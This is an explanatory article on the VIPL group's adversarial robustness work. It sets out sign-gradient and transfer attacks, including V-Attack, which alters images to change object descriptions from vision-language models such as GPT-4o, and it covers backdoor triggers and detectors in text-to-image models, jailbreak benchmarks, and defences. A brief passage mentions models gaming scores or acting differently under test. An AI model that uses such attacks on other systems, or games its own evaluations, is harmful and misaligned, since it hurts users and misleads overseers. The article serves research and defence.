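# Adversarial Robustness Research at the VIPL Group, Institute of Computing Technology, Chinese Academy of Sciences

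## The laboratory, adversarial examples and trustworthy AI

The Visual Information Processing and Learning group (VIPL) is a computer vision laboratory at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. It is best known for face recognition. Since about 2021, a team there has also worked on adversarial robustness, studying how deliberately altered inputs make a model fail and how to build models that withstand them.

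Wen Gao, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, founded the laboratory in 1997. In an undated history, VIPL reports more than 20 research fellows, more than 80 doctoral and master's students and more than 500 published papers. The laboratory won second-class national science prizes in 2005 and 2015. Its parent, the Institute of Computing Technology, lists five research divisions: artificial intelligence, microprocessors, computer systems, networks and data science.

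Three senior researchers, Shiguang Shan, Jie Zhang and Xilin Chen, frequently co-author the robustness papers. Shan joined the institute in 2002, became a full professor in 2010 and directs the academy's Key Laboratory of Intelligent Information Processing, which houses VIPL. His main subject is face perception, according to VIPL's *Shiguang Shan* page. Zhang, now a professor at the institute, leads much of the robustness work and also has a background in face research. He finished his doctorate under Shan in 2017, according to his personal homepage. The publication list on VIPL's *Jie Zhang* page opens with papers about locating the eyes, nose and mouth in a photograph, and its first paper on adversarial attacks dates from 2021. Chen is a Fellow of the engineering society IEEE.

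Robustness is a small part of the laboratory's work. Its website lists ten research groups, whose subjects include sign language, lip reading, emotion recognition and medical images. According to VIPL's *Research Events* page, CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, accepted ten VIPL papers in 2026; one of them is on Zhang's publication list. The bibliographic database entry *Shiguang Shan* lists at least 565 papers by Shan since 2000, and only a small fraction of the titles concern attacks or defences.

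### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a model get it wrong. During training, an algorithm measures the model's error on an image and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. An attacker uses the same measurement to adjust the image so that the error increases, leaving the parameters unchanged.

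The attacker may change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so papers quote the budget as a fraction of 255. At ε = 4/255, the attacker can change a pixel value of 100 only to a value between 96 and 104.

Most of the attacks in this field are variations on one short loop, the iterative sign-gradient attack. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *V-Attack*, write its central step as

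$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

Here δ (delta) is the perturbation, a grid of small numbers that the attacker adds to the original image x. It starts at zero. L is the quantity the attacker wants to make large, which for an ordinary classifier is the model's error on the correct label. The gradient ∇L gives, for each pixel value, how fast L would grow if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number in the gradient, +1 or −1. The step size α (alpha) sets how far each value moves per round, and clip cuts back any value that exceeds the budget. The attacker repeats the step a fixed number of times and returns x + δ.

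With a step size of 1/255, the earlier pixel of value 100 goes to 101, 102, 103 and 104 over four rounds if its gradient stays positive. The fifth round would take it to 105, but the clip puts it back at 104.

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately. For small changes, L grows by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ, the sum over all pixel values of gradient times change. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, that sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient, which gives ε Σ |gᵢ|. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so shifts that are individually invisible can add up to a large effect on the model. The approximation holds only close to the current image, so the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

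The same loop, with a different L, is used to attack a large vision-language model (LVLM). An LVLM joins a language model to an image encoder so that it can describe images and answer questions about them. It has no single correct label to push away from, so Nie and colleagues choose an L that grows as the relevant parts of the image come to resemble one word ("cat") more than another ("dog") in the encoder's internal representation.

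All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires access to the model's parameters. An attack with that access is called a white-box attack. Someone attacking a commercial service normally lacks it and must make a black-box attack. Attackers in this position usually compute the gradient on a surrogate, a different model that they can download, and hope that the resulting image also fools the target. An adversarial example's transferability is how well it fools models other than the one it was made against, and much of VIPL's attack research is aimed at increasing it.

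How well an attack transfers depends heavily on what the two models have in common. In *REVAL*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used a standard form of the loop above to attack the image encoder of one LVLM, InstructBLIP, then showed the altered images to other models. InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B, which uses the same family of encoder, fell from 71.4 to 30.3 on a 100-point accuracy scale. Models with different encoders lost only about 2 to 5 points, but they could lose more under stronger black-box attacks, which optimise one image against several surrogates at once instead of the single surrogate used here.

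### Trustworthy AI as VIPL practises it

"Trustworthy AI" loosely refers to the properties people want from a system beyond good average accuracy, such as resistance to tampering, truthfulness, fairness and privacy. VIPL classes its robustness work as trustworthy AI. Its site has a page for an *AI Safety and Trustworthiness Group*, which lists Zhang and Shan as leaders and no other members. The group's stated aim is to analyse how defects arise in algorithms, build a system for evaluating their security and find ways to reduce the risks, so that algorithms become "trustworthy, manageable, and controllable". Funding comes from the academy's Strategic Priority Research Program, the National Key R&D Program and the National Natural Science Foundation.

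The group's page lists five lines of work. The first is adversarial attacks and defences. The stated goal of the attack work is transferability, and the defence work covers robust architectures and efficient adversarial training. The other four are backdoors, generalisation to data unlike the training data, security assessment of multimodal models, and detection of forged or fake faces in digital media and in front of a camera.

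A reader searching for this work by affiliation could easily miss its connection with VIPL, because the same people at the same institute have published under different laboratory names. The group's papers from 2024 and early 2025 list the Key Laboratory of AI Safety of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, at the Institute of Computing Technology. *V-Attack*, from November 2025, lists the "State Key Laboratory of AI Safety" at the same institute, though its first author's e-mail address is still a VIPL one.

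REVAL shows most clearly what the group includes in trustworthiness. It is a benchmark of more than 144,000 image-and-question samples, which Zhang and colleagues used to test 26 LVLMs. One half covers reliability: whether a model perceives correctly, invents things that are not in the picture, and still performs well when the picture is attacked or of poor quality. The other half, "values", covers bias, moral judgement, toxic content, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and privacy.

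A model's score on one of these properties is a poor guide to its score on another. GPT-4o, the best model overall at 72.8 out of 100, scored 92.4 on toxicity but 65.9 on jailbreaks and 61.8 on privacy leakage. Ordinary image corruption changed most models' scores by less than a point. Misleading text written into the picture, known as a typographic attack, lowered GPT-4o's score by 19 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by nearly 17. The transferred pixel-level attack lowered both scores far less. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is now of historical interest. The contrast between accidental and deliberate damage is the more useful result, because it means that testing a model on blurred or noisy images cannot replace testing it under attack.

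### Backdoors in image generators

The strand of research closest to adversarial robustness concerns backdoors. An adversarial example changes only a model's input, whereas a backdoor attack changes the model itself so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. VIPL studies backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture by removing noise over many steps. Millions of people download such models from open platforms, usually with no way to tell whether someone has planted a trigger that makes the model produce a picture the attacker chose.

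Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, looked for traces of the trigger in the model's cross-attention maps, which record where each word of the prompt influences the picture. In a normal prompt, "dog" and "beach" have different maps. They found that a trigger, which has to override the rest of the prompt, makes the other words' maps look alike. Their first detector, FTT, measures how far the maps lie from their average and flags the prompt when the spread is too small. Their second, CDA, feeds the covariance of the maps to a trained classifier. To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, the method splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from one half, keeps whichever half still produces the suspicious content, and repeats.

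Against two known attacks, detection reached an F1 score of 88.9% and locating the trigger reached 86.4%. For detection, F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are poisoned with the share of poisoned prompts that the detector flags.

Newer attacks got past these detectors within a year. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested both on five attacks, alongside a new method, DAA. The new method follows how the maps change from one step to the next, and in particular the map of the marker that ends the prompt. In poisoned prompts this map changes more slowly than the others do. The stronger of two versions, DAA-S, also models how the maps influence one another. The F1 scores, in per cent, were:

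| Attack | Form of the trigger | T2IShield, FTT | T2IShield, CDA | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | look-alike character | 96.9 | 97.6 | 99.0 |
| Villan | word | 80.0 | 88.0 | 96.5 |
| EvilEdit | phrase | 7.8 | 1.7 | 74.8 |
| IBA | sentence structure | 0.7 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| BadT2I | invisible character | 22.2 | 0.0 | 60.5 |

DAA-S scored 79.5% on average, compared with 41.5% for the better of the old detectors. It is also faster, taking 0.41 seconds per prompt compared with about 3.2, because it needs only the first few steps of image generation.

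The gap in F1 overstates the advance. Wang and colleagues fitted DAA's thresholds on examples of the same five attacks (with different triggers), while FTT ran with a fixed threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold, and guessing gives 50%. DAA-S has an average AUC of 87.7%, compared with 80.0% for FTT. Against IBA, FTT's F1 is almost zero but its AUC is 94%, so it still detected the signal but its threshold was in the wrong place. DAA-S has an AUC of only 61% on BadT2I. The journal version adds a sixth attack and has slightly lower averages, at 79.3% for F1 and 86.3% for AUC, as VIPL (2025) reported when the paper was accepted.

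IBA, short for invisible backdoor attack, came from the same circle of researchers. The database entry *Shiguang Shan* includes the 2025 paper that introduced it. The attack fits the group's stated goals, since its page lists both hiding backdoors better and detecting them. A detector that its own developers have tried to evade is more valuable than one tested only against older attacks, though it remains untested against new attacks invented by outsiders.

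### Robustness among safety research priorities

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities indicates where such work fits in the wider field. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government safety institutes and universities, prepared it around a meeting in May 2026. They sorted research into four areas: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society resilient to failures. Adversarial robustness has its own heading in the second area, under system design. A few pages later, the document covers attacks again in the form of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does.

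The contributors use the term more narrowly than VIPL does. They are mainly concerned with safeguards on general-purpose models and with inputs that get such a model to help with a crime. They cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production systems, and they call adversarial training, the standard remedy, flawed. They do not cover narrow systems, so their scope leaves out most of VIPL's experiments on image classifiers and face recognition, where the harm is a wrong label or identity. The group's attacks on LVLMs fit better, because the contributors count images among the ways to attack a multimodal model.

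Research on what goals a model pursues addresses a different problem from robustness research. In a robustness experiment, the right answer is known in advance, such as that a picture shows a dog or a face belongs to a particular person, and the experimenter tests whether a small change to the input makes the model get it wrong. Research on goals examines what a model is trying to do when it has understood its input correctly, for instance whether it games the scoring of a task or behaves differently when it detects a test. Solving one problem does not solve the other, since a model could resist every perturbation within the budget and still pursue an aim nobody intended, or have acceptable aims and still mistake one person for another because of a printed pattern.

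VIPL's work closest to the question of goals is its tests of "value misalignment", such as the moral judgement part of REVAL. These tests score a model's answers about situations in pictures, not how it behaves when acting on its own. Zhang's current list of research topics also includes the safety of autonomous agents and the measurement and alignment of values, but the papers listed below it, up to 2026, are still almost all about images and video.

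## Attack experiments on digital images

Four VIPL attack papers written between 2021 and 2025 address the problem that an image altered to fool one model often fails to fool another, even when both classify the original correctly. An attacker who can compute gradients only on a surrogate model therefore needs a perturbation that depends as little as possible on that model's peculiarities.

Researchers still disagree about why only some perturbations transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2015 that perturbations transfer because they line up closely with a model's weights. Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that this does not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, according to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025). Later explanations concern the parts of an image that each model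 relies on. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) illustrates that two models can give an image the same label while relying on different regions, so a perturbation aimed at one model's regions may miss the other's. In the experiments of *Defense That Attacks* (2025), ordinary models relied on small areas of the image, which made each perturbation largely specific to one model. Closely related models such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201 were an exception because they learn very similar features.

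On this account, an attack overfits its surrogate model much as a model can overfit its training data, so the natural remedy is to add variety.

### Practising on a held-out model

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, built a rehearsal of the transfer into the attack itself. Their method, MGAA, starts from ten models to which the attacker has full access. In each round, the program draws a few of them at random. It attacks all but one of these together, using several steps of the iterative sign-gradient attack, and so moves the image from xᵢ to a temporary version, xᵢ,ₖ. From there it takes one more step, this time against the model it left out, and reaches xᵢ,ₘₜ. It then returns to xᵢ and adds only that last step:

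$$x_{i+1} = x_i + (x_{i,mt} - x_{i,K})$$

The joint attack therefore only determines where the program measures the held-out model's gradient. The program then draws a new set of models for the next round. In the ImageNet tests, each of the 40 rounds changed a pixel value by at most 0.4 on the 0–255 scale, so the total change could reach the full budget of 16.

The argument for the method uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slope there. Write Jₑ for the error of the jointly attacked models, Jₕ for the error of the held-out model and α for the step size. Then

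$$J_h\big(x + \alpha \nabla J_e(x)\big) \approx J_h(x) + \alpha\, \nabla J_e(x) \cdot \nabla J_h(x)$$

The last term is the dot product of the two gradients, which is large when they point the same way. Raising the left-hand side therefore favours images at which the same changes do damage across the models. A change that works on several models for the same reason should also work on another model.

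This makes the method plausible but does not prove that it works. The approximation holds for one small step along the exact gradient, but the joint attack takes several steps, each using only the signs of the gradient's components. The program also ignores how the joint attack's displacement varies with x, so it only partly follows the gradient of this expression. The most important limitation is that the held-out model is one of the attacker's own ten, and agreement among those ten does not guarantee agreement with a model outside that set.

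Yuan and colleagues also measured the alignment on three black-box models as the cosine of the angle between the finished perturbation and each model's gradient. A cosine of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For TI-DIM, an existing attack, the cosines were between −0.10 and −0.07, and adding MGAA raised them to between 0.07 and 0.11. These values are small but far larger than random directions would give in an image with 268,203 pixel values. However, TI-DIM had negative cosines and still fooled the same three models on more than 96% of images in an untargeted test, so alignment measured this way cannot account for most of an attack's success.

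The largest gains came in targeted attacks, where the model must give one chosen wrong label. (In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts.) Yuan and colleagues added MGAA to three existing attacks and tried them on 1,000 ImageNet images. MIM accumulates gradients from earlier steps, DIM also resizes and pads the image at random, and TI-DIM also blurs the gradient. The average success rates, in per cent, were:

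| Attack | 10 white-box models, alone | 10 white-box models, with MGAA | 5 black-box models, alone | 5 black-box models, with MGAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 75.8 | 96.3 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| DIM | 67.4 | 95.1 | 19.4 | 47.9 |
| TI-DIM | 42.9 | 85.5 | 23.9 | 38.2 |

The paper's introduction attributes gains of 27.67% and 28.52% to TI-DIM and gives the number of black-box models as six. According to the detailed results, these gains are in percentage points and were achieved by DIM, and the second covers five models. TI-DIM gained 42.7 percentage points on the white-box models and 14.3 on the black-box models.

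The black-box averages also combine widely different success rates. With MGAA, DIM succeeded on 65.5% and 62.7% of images against two ordinary networks, both related to networks among the attacker's ten. It succeeded on only 3.5% against a version of Inception-v3 trained on adversarial examples.

In untargeted attacks, the existing methods left little room for improvement. Attacking one of the ten surrogate models at random in each step fooled six black-box models on 79.5% of images on average. Attacking all ten together, as TI-DIM does, raised this to 92.1%, and the full MGAA method reached 94.6%. Most of the improvement came from attacking the surrogates together, and the held-out step added a little more. Yuan and colleagues did not explain why that step helps so much more in targeted attacks. MGAA's extra computation does not account for its gain over TI-DIM, because a shortened version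 that took about as long per image still outperformed TI-DIM on every black-box model.

Transforming the image can also add variety. In *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*, Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021) replaced fixed operations such as DIM's random resizing with a combination chosen for each image. They trained a network to predict how often an attack using a given combination would fool a set of other models, then searched for the combination with the highest predicted success rate. Against eleven defences, they reported average improvements of 15.88% with one surrogate and 5.87% with several. The smaller improvement with several surrogates is consistent with the overfitting account, since using several already provides some variety. Rescaling was the most effective single operation, and geometric changes helped more than colour changes.

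### The case against the sign function

The standard attack keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* that this throws away useful information. The journal IEEE TPAMI accepted the paper in February 2024, according to VIPL (2024).

Suppose an image had only two pixel values and the gradient were (0.8, 0.1), so that the first value mattered eight times as much as the second. The sign function turns this into (1, 1). The true gradient lies about 7 degrees from the first axis and the new direction lies at 45 degrees, so the step is about 38 degrees off course. The proposed method, APAA, multiplies the gradient by a scaling factor γ (gamma) instead:

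$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(x_t + \gamma \cdot \nabla J(x_t)\big)$$

With γ = 1.25, the step in the example is (1, 0.125), which keeps the original direction. Only the clip can still bend it.

The sign function is still the best choice for a single small step under a per-pixel limit, even though its step points at an angle to the gradient. If each value may move by at most 1, the sign step (1, 1) raises the error by about 0.9, while the scaled step (1, 0.125) raises it by about 0.81. Scaling can do better only over many steps, as the gradient changes along the way, or on other models, where a small entry in the surrogate's gradient may be irrelevant.

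On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, APAA raised the success rate of targeted black-box attacks by about 8 to 12 percentage points. The gains for untargeted attacks on ImageNet were smaller. With four surrogate models, APAA raised the average success rate of TIM, an attack that blurs the gradient, from 80.7% to 85.1% against twelve defended models, while the average change to a pixel value fell from 10.3 to 9.0.

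A second version of APAA uses a small network to set γ for each image and step. Its values averaged 8.4 and 7.7, close to the 8 that the researchers had found by searching, and the success rates were about the same or slightly higher, so its main benefit is avoiding that search. When they trained the network against a single model, it output the largest factors it could and transferability dropped sharply, which is another case of overfitting to a surrogate.

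Yuan and colleagues also argue theoretically that scaling improves transfer, but their argument is not the proof they call it. It starts from a correlation other researchers had observed in experiments, that perturbations transfer better when the altered pixels interact less. The derivation then drops higher-order terms and ignores the clipping step. It also treats the sign function as multiplication by a very large factor, which would leave the direction unchanged, even though their objection to the sign function is that it changes the direction. They provide better evidence by measuring the interaction directly on 1,000 CIFAR10 images, where it was weaker with scaling.

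*Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023), from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, makes the same criticism. Its example is the gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸), which the sign function also turns into (1, 1) although the second value hardly matters. The method takes the logarithm of each entry's size, compares it with the average, squeezes the result into a fixed range and restores the sign. This gives (1.46, 0.54), which is closer to the true direction but still about 20 degrees off. In two dimensions the formula gives the same pair of sizes for any two unequal entries, so the gradient (0.8, 0.1) would be about 13 degrees off. APAA preserves the direction more accurately, while the Huazhong method guarantees that every pixel value moves by a useful amount.

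Han and colleagues also tested how much of their improvement came from rescaling. They combined it with sampling, which averages the gradient over several slightly shifted copies of the image. When generated on Inception-v3, the plain sign attack fooled six other models on 11.5% of images on average. Rescaling alone raised this to 16.9%, sampling alone to 28.7%, and both together to 40.3%. When the attack already included sampling and a set of image transformations, rescaling added only about one percentage point. The sign function therefore weakens the attack somewhat, but averaging the gradient helps an attacker more than preserving its exact proportions.

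### V-Attack: changing one object in a picture

The targets of the 2021 papers are now mainly of historical interest. V-Attack, the group's most recent attack on this list, targets large vision-language models. It tries to change one object in the model's description of an image while leaving the rest unchanged. Nie and colleagues traced the weakness of earlier attempts to the part of the image encoder they acted on.

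An encoder of this type cuts the picture into small square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a patch feature. In every layer, attention updates each patch feature with information from the others. By the last layer, the feature for a patch showing part of a dog also contains information about the grass and sky. Nie and colleagues found that a few strongly active channels dominate these features, and that the same channels stand out in the encoder's summary of the whole image. An attack on the patch features therefore disturbs both local and global content.

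"Value" features are the content that each patch contributes to the others in an attention layer, before the layer mixes it. They already include some information from other patches, mixed in by earlier layers, but the dominant channels are much weaker in them. Nie and colleagues checked this on CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one space, by comparing features with words. The best match for "dog" had a similarity of 0.28 among the value features and 0.22 among the patch features; for "horse", the similarities were 0.33 and 0.25. V-Attack finds the value features that match the original object and shifts them towards the word for a different object.

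The main test used 300 photographs. GPT-4o picked an object in each and proposed a replacement. The target models then captioned the altered pictures and answered questions about the object. GPT-4o also scored each answer 1 if it named only the replacement, 0 if it named only the original, and 0.5 otherwise. The best earlier method, M-Attack, used the same three surrogates.

| Target | Captions, M-Attack | Captions, V-Attack | Questions, M-Attack | Questions, V-Attack |
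|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.370 | 0.504 | 0.363 | 0.453 |
| InternVL | 0.405 | 0.536 | 0.409 | 0.555 |
| DeepseekVL | 0.483 | 0.560 | 0.398 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.668 | 0.475 | 0.597 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.567 | 0.411 | 0.560 |

Nie and colleagues report an average improvement of 36%. This is a relative gain, and it matches only the result for questions, where the score rose by 0.149. The relative gain for captions was 26%.

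An answer that names neither object earns half a point, so the scores are not the share of images fooled. An attack that only made the object unrecognisable could score 0.5. Answers that are vague by accident add little to the scores, since the weakest attacks in the comparison scored below 0.05. Three other language models gave nearly the same scores as GPT-4o, which suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of judge. This agreement doesn't validate the half-points, because all four models followed the same rules.

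A comparison on 1,000 ImageNet pictures isolates the new method's contribution better. Nie and colleagues ran an attack on all the patch features with the same surrogates and image transformations, and V-Attack's captioning scores were 0.07 to 0.10 higher. Part of that margin comes from finding the right region first. Without this step, the DeepseekVL score for questions fell from 0.636 to 0.463. Another baseline used the same region-finding step but attacked patch features, and it also did worse than V-Attack on every model. This result supports the claim about value features most directly.

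V-Attack still works better on models that share parts with the model used to craft the attack. When Nie and colleagues used only the CLIP encoder that LLaVA contains, V-Attack scored 0.554 on LLaVA's captions but 0.283 on InternVL's and 0.210 on DeepseekVL's. They also kept the sign function that the group's 2021 paper criticised.

Caption scores varied widely among commercial models from 2025, with 0.534 for GPT-5, 0.453 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.263 for Claude 4. The reasoning model o3 scored 0.589, so extra reasoning gave no clear protection. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the scores do not apply to their successors.

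### What the success rates measure

A successful transfer shows that someone without access to a model can make it fail within the stated budget. A failed transfer is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because another attack may succeed within the same budget. With MGAA, the targeted DIM attack succeeded on only 3.5% of images against the adversarially trained Inception-v3, but TI-DIM reached 37.3% on the same model with the same budget.

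The choice of target models matters as much. Every ImageNet model in the MGAA tests is a convolutional network, the dominant design before the transformers that now underlie most vision-language models. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) re-tested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types and found that earlier work had often overestimated transferability. The ranking of the attacks also changed, and no single image fooled all 18 models. These results weaken the claim in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) that a highly transferable attack exploits fundamental vulnerabilities rather than the weaknesses of particular models. Many networks clearly share some weaknesses, but a high average success rate on chosen targets cannot show that all networks share them.

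*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and found no standard framework for comparing transfer attacks. Definitions of success also differ. M-Attack's developers reported a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o in their paper's title, but the method scored about 0.5 on the narrower task of replacing one object.

An attacker also can't tell from an average success rate whether a particular image will work. According to *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Katzir and Elovici concluded in 2021 that it is nearly impossible to predict this reliably for an unseen model. This is a serious problem for an attacker who has only one attempt, but it matters little if the attacker can try many images unnoticed.

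### The dispute over publishing attacks

Publishing these methods gives attackers working techniques. For V-Attack, it also gives them the code, which VIPL (2026) linked to when it announced that the CVPR conference had accepted the paper.

The researchers argue that attacks help defence by exposing weaknesses. In the MGAA paper, Yuan and colleagues call attack and defence complementary and expect research on attacks to eventually make models more reliable. The paper on image transformations compares the two to a spear and a shield, each driving the other's development. Nie and colleagues present V-Attack as a guide for future defences.

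This reply is convincing for attacks in general, since adversarial training, a leading defence, needs attacks to produce its training images. It is less convincing for improvements in transferability. A company has its own model's parameters and can run stronger white-box attacks, so better transfer mainly helps people without that access. But those people include independent auditors, and tests like the ones on GPT-5 and Claude 4 give the public information that the companies might not volunteer. A new method also adds limited danger when it improves only moderately on one already public, as V-Attack does on M-Attack.

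Experiments in *Defense That Attacks* indicate that adversarially trained models make better surrogates for attackers than ordinary models do. Releasing a robust model therefore also gives attackers a better tool, so withholding attack papers would not remove the problem.

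## Defence experiments on digital images

The leading defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images that the training program makes as it goes along. Doing this from scratch is too expensive for most large vision models, so VIPL usually takes a finished model and trains it further on attacked images. Researchers call this adversarial fine-tuning and write it as a min-max problem:

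$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x_a-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x_a),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here F is the model, θ (theta) its parameters, x a training image, y the correct label and xₐ an altered version of the image. The inner part is a search for the alteration within the budget ε that raises the error L the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to lower that error, averaged over the training images. In practice the program approximates both parts by running a few steps of the iterative sign-gradient attack on a batch of images, updating the parameters once, and attacking the next batch with the updated model. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about eleven passes through the network and back instead of one.

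Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images and produces robustness that carries over poorly to new data. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the loss of clean accuracy in CLIP, which classifies images by comparing them with class descriptions. CLIP's clean accuracy averaged 60.0% on 16 datasets, but 47.0% after adversarial fine-tuning on one of them, TinyImageNet. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on TinyImageNet and by 32 on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs.

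### Why the choice of attack matters

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and a weak attack overstates it. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make such overestimates less likely. It runs several attacks in turn and sets their step sizes automatically, so that poor tuning doesn't inflate the result. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of the attacks. At ε = 1/255, the original CLIP, which has no defence, kept an accuracy of 17.4% under Wang and colleagues' ten-step attack but only 1.7% under AutoAttack.

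No fixed set of attacks suits every defence. Some defences clean up the image before classifying it, or add randomness. An attacker who knows this can include the clean-up step in the gradient calculation, or average the gradient over many random runs. An attack designed for a specific defence in this way is called an adaptive attack. Adversarial fine-tuning changes only the model's parameters, so an ordinary white-box attack already targets the whole defence.

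### FullLoRA: training small added matrices

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so the user has to store a second complete copy of the model. *FullLoRA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) freezes the original parameters and trains only small additions. It builds on LoRA, a common method that replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. A 768 by 768 matrix W has 589,824 entries, while B and A together have 49,152 at the paper's rank of 32.

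They then compared a normally trained vision transformer with an adversarially trained one. The two differed most in the layers that rescale features before each block, which LoRA leaves frozen. FullLoRA therefore places a trainable rescaling step, LN, in front of each pair of matrices, so that a layer computes

$$h = Wx + BA\cdot \mathrm{LN}(x)$$

It also adds these modules to the first and last layers of the network, which LoRA normally skips. The results for the ViT-B model, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, were:

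| Dataset | Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Full fine-tuning | 85.2 | 82.8 | 48.3 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR10 | LoRA | 4.7 | 84.1 | 45.1 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR10 | FullLoRA | 4.9 | 87.2 | 47.0 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | Full fine-tuning | 86.8 | 73.8 | 47.4 | 207 |
| ImageNet | LoRA | 4.9 | 73.8 | 42.3 | 151 |
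| ImageNet | FullLoRA | 5.0 | 74.0 | 45.2 | 153 |

FullLoRA trains about 6% of the parameters but saves only a quarter of the time, because every attack step still runs through the whole network. Its robust accuracy is 1.3 points below full fine-tuning on CIFAR10, 2.2 on ImageNet and 3.6 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The rescaling step, the main new idea, accounts for the smaller part of the gain over LoRA. On CIFAR10, adding ordinary LoRA matrices to the first and last layers raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points, and the rescaling step added another 0.7. Yuan and colleagues repeated the CIFAR10 training five times and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points in robust accuracy, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain FullLoRA's result.

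### The Robust Attention Mechanism: limiting one patch's reach

Semantic segmentation means labelling every pixel in a picture, for instance as road, sign or person. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who controls only one region of the picture, for example by sticking an adversarial patch on a road sign. The researchers put a 150-by-150-pixel patch in a corner and tried to change the labels across the whole picture.

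The attack's score was the mean intersection over union (mIoU) between the model's output and the labels the attacker wanted, so a higher score means a more successful attack. mIoU is the area where the two agree on a class divided by the area that either one assigns to that class, averaged over all classes.

The score was higher for models with a larger receptive field, the part of the image that influences the label of a given pixel. A convolutional network with a small receptive field scored 5.9%, a transformer with attention limited to local windows scored 29.3%, and a transformer with global attention scored 74.6%. These models differ in other ways, but two more tests suggest that attention is the cause. PoolFormer, a transformer that uses simple pooling instead of attention, scored 9.6%, and a convolutional network with global attention added scored 40.4%.

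In a global attention layer, the new feature at each position is a weighted average of features from every position in the picture, with more weight given to features that match better. An attacker can shape the patch so that it matches almost everything and dominates the average even at the far side of the picture. In a convolutional layer, by contrast, each position draws only on its neighbours.

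A wide receptive field can help image classifiers. Earlier researchers found that global attention made them more robust than local attention did when the attacker slightly changed every pixel. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a classifier can rely on undamaged regions, whereas a segmentation model has to get every region right.

Their defence, the Robust Attention Mechanism (RAM), caps the attention weights. It first squeezes each raw matching score A into a limited range:

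$$A' = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{A}{1+|A|}+1\right)\cdot \log\!\left((N-1)\,\frac{T}{1-T}\right)$$

N is the number of positions and T is the largest weight allowed, set to 0.3. The first factor lies between 0 and 1, so A′ lies between 0 and the logarithm. In the worst case, one position has the highest possible score and all the others have 0. Converting these scores to weights gives that position exactly T. RAM also drops half of the weights at random, including when the model is in use, but this adds little. In one ablation, the cap alone reduced the attacker's score from 49.3% to 34.1%, and both together reduced it to 33.7%.

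The cap applies to each position separately, while a large patch covers many. Ten positions at the maximum could still take about 81% of the weight together, which may be why much of the attack survived. On UPerNet with global attention, RAM reduced the attacker's score from 79.2% to 51.7% and lowered clean mIoU by 0.7 points. On SegFormer, another such model, RAM raised the share of pixels outside the patch that were labelled correctly under attack from 7.6% to 13.9%, compared with 82% on clean pictures.

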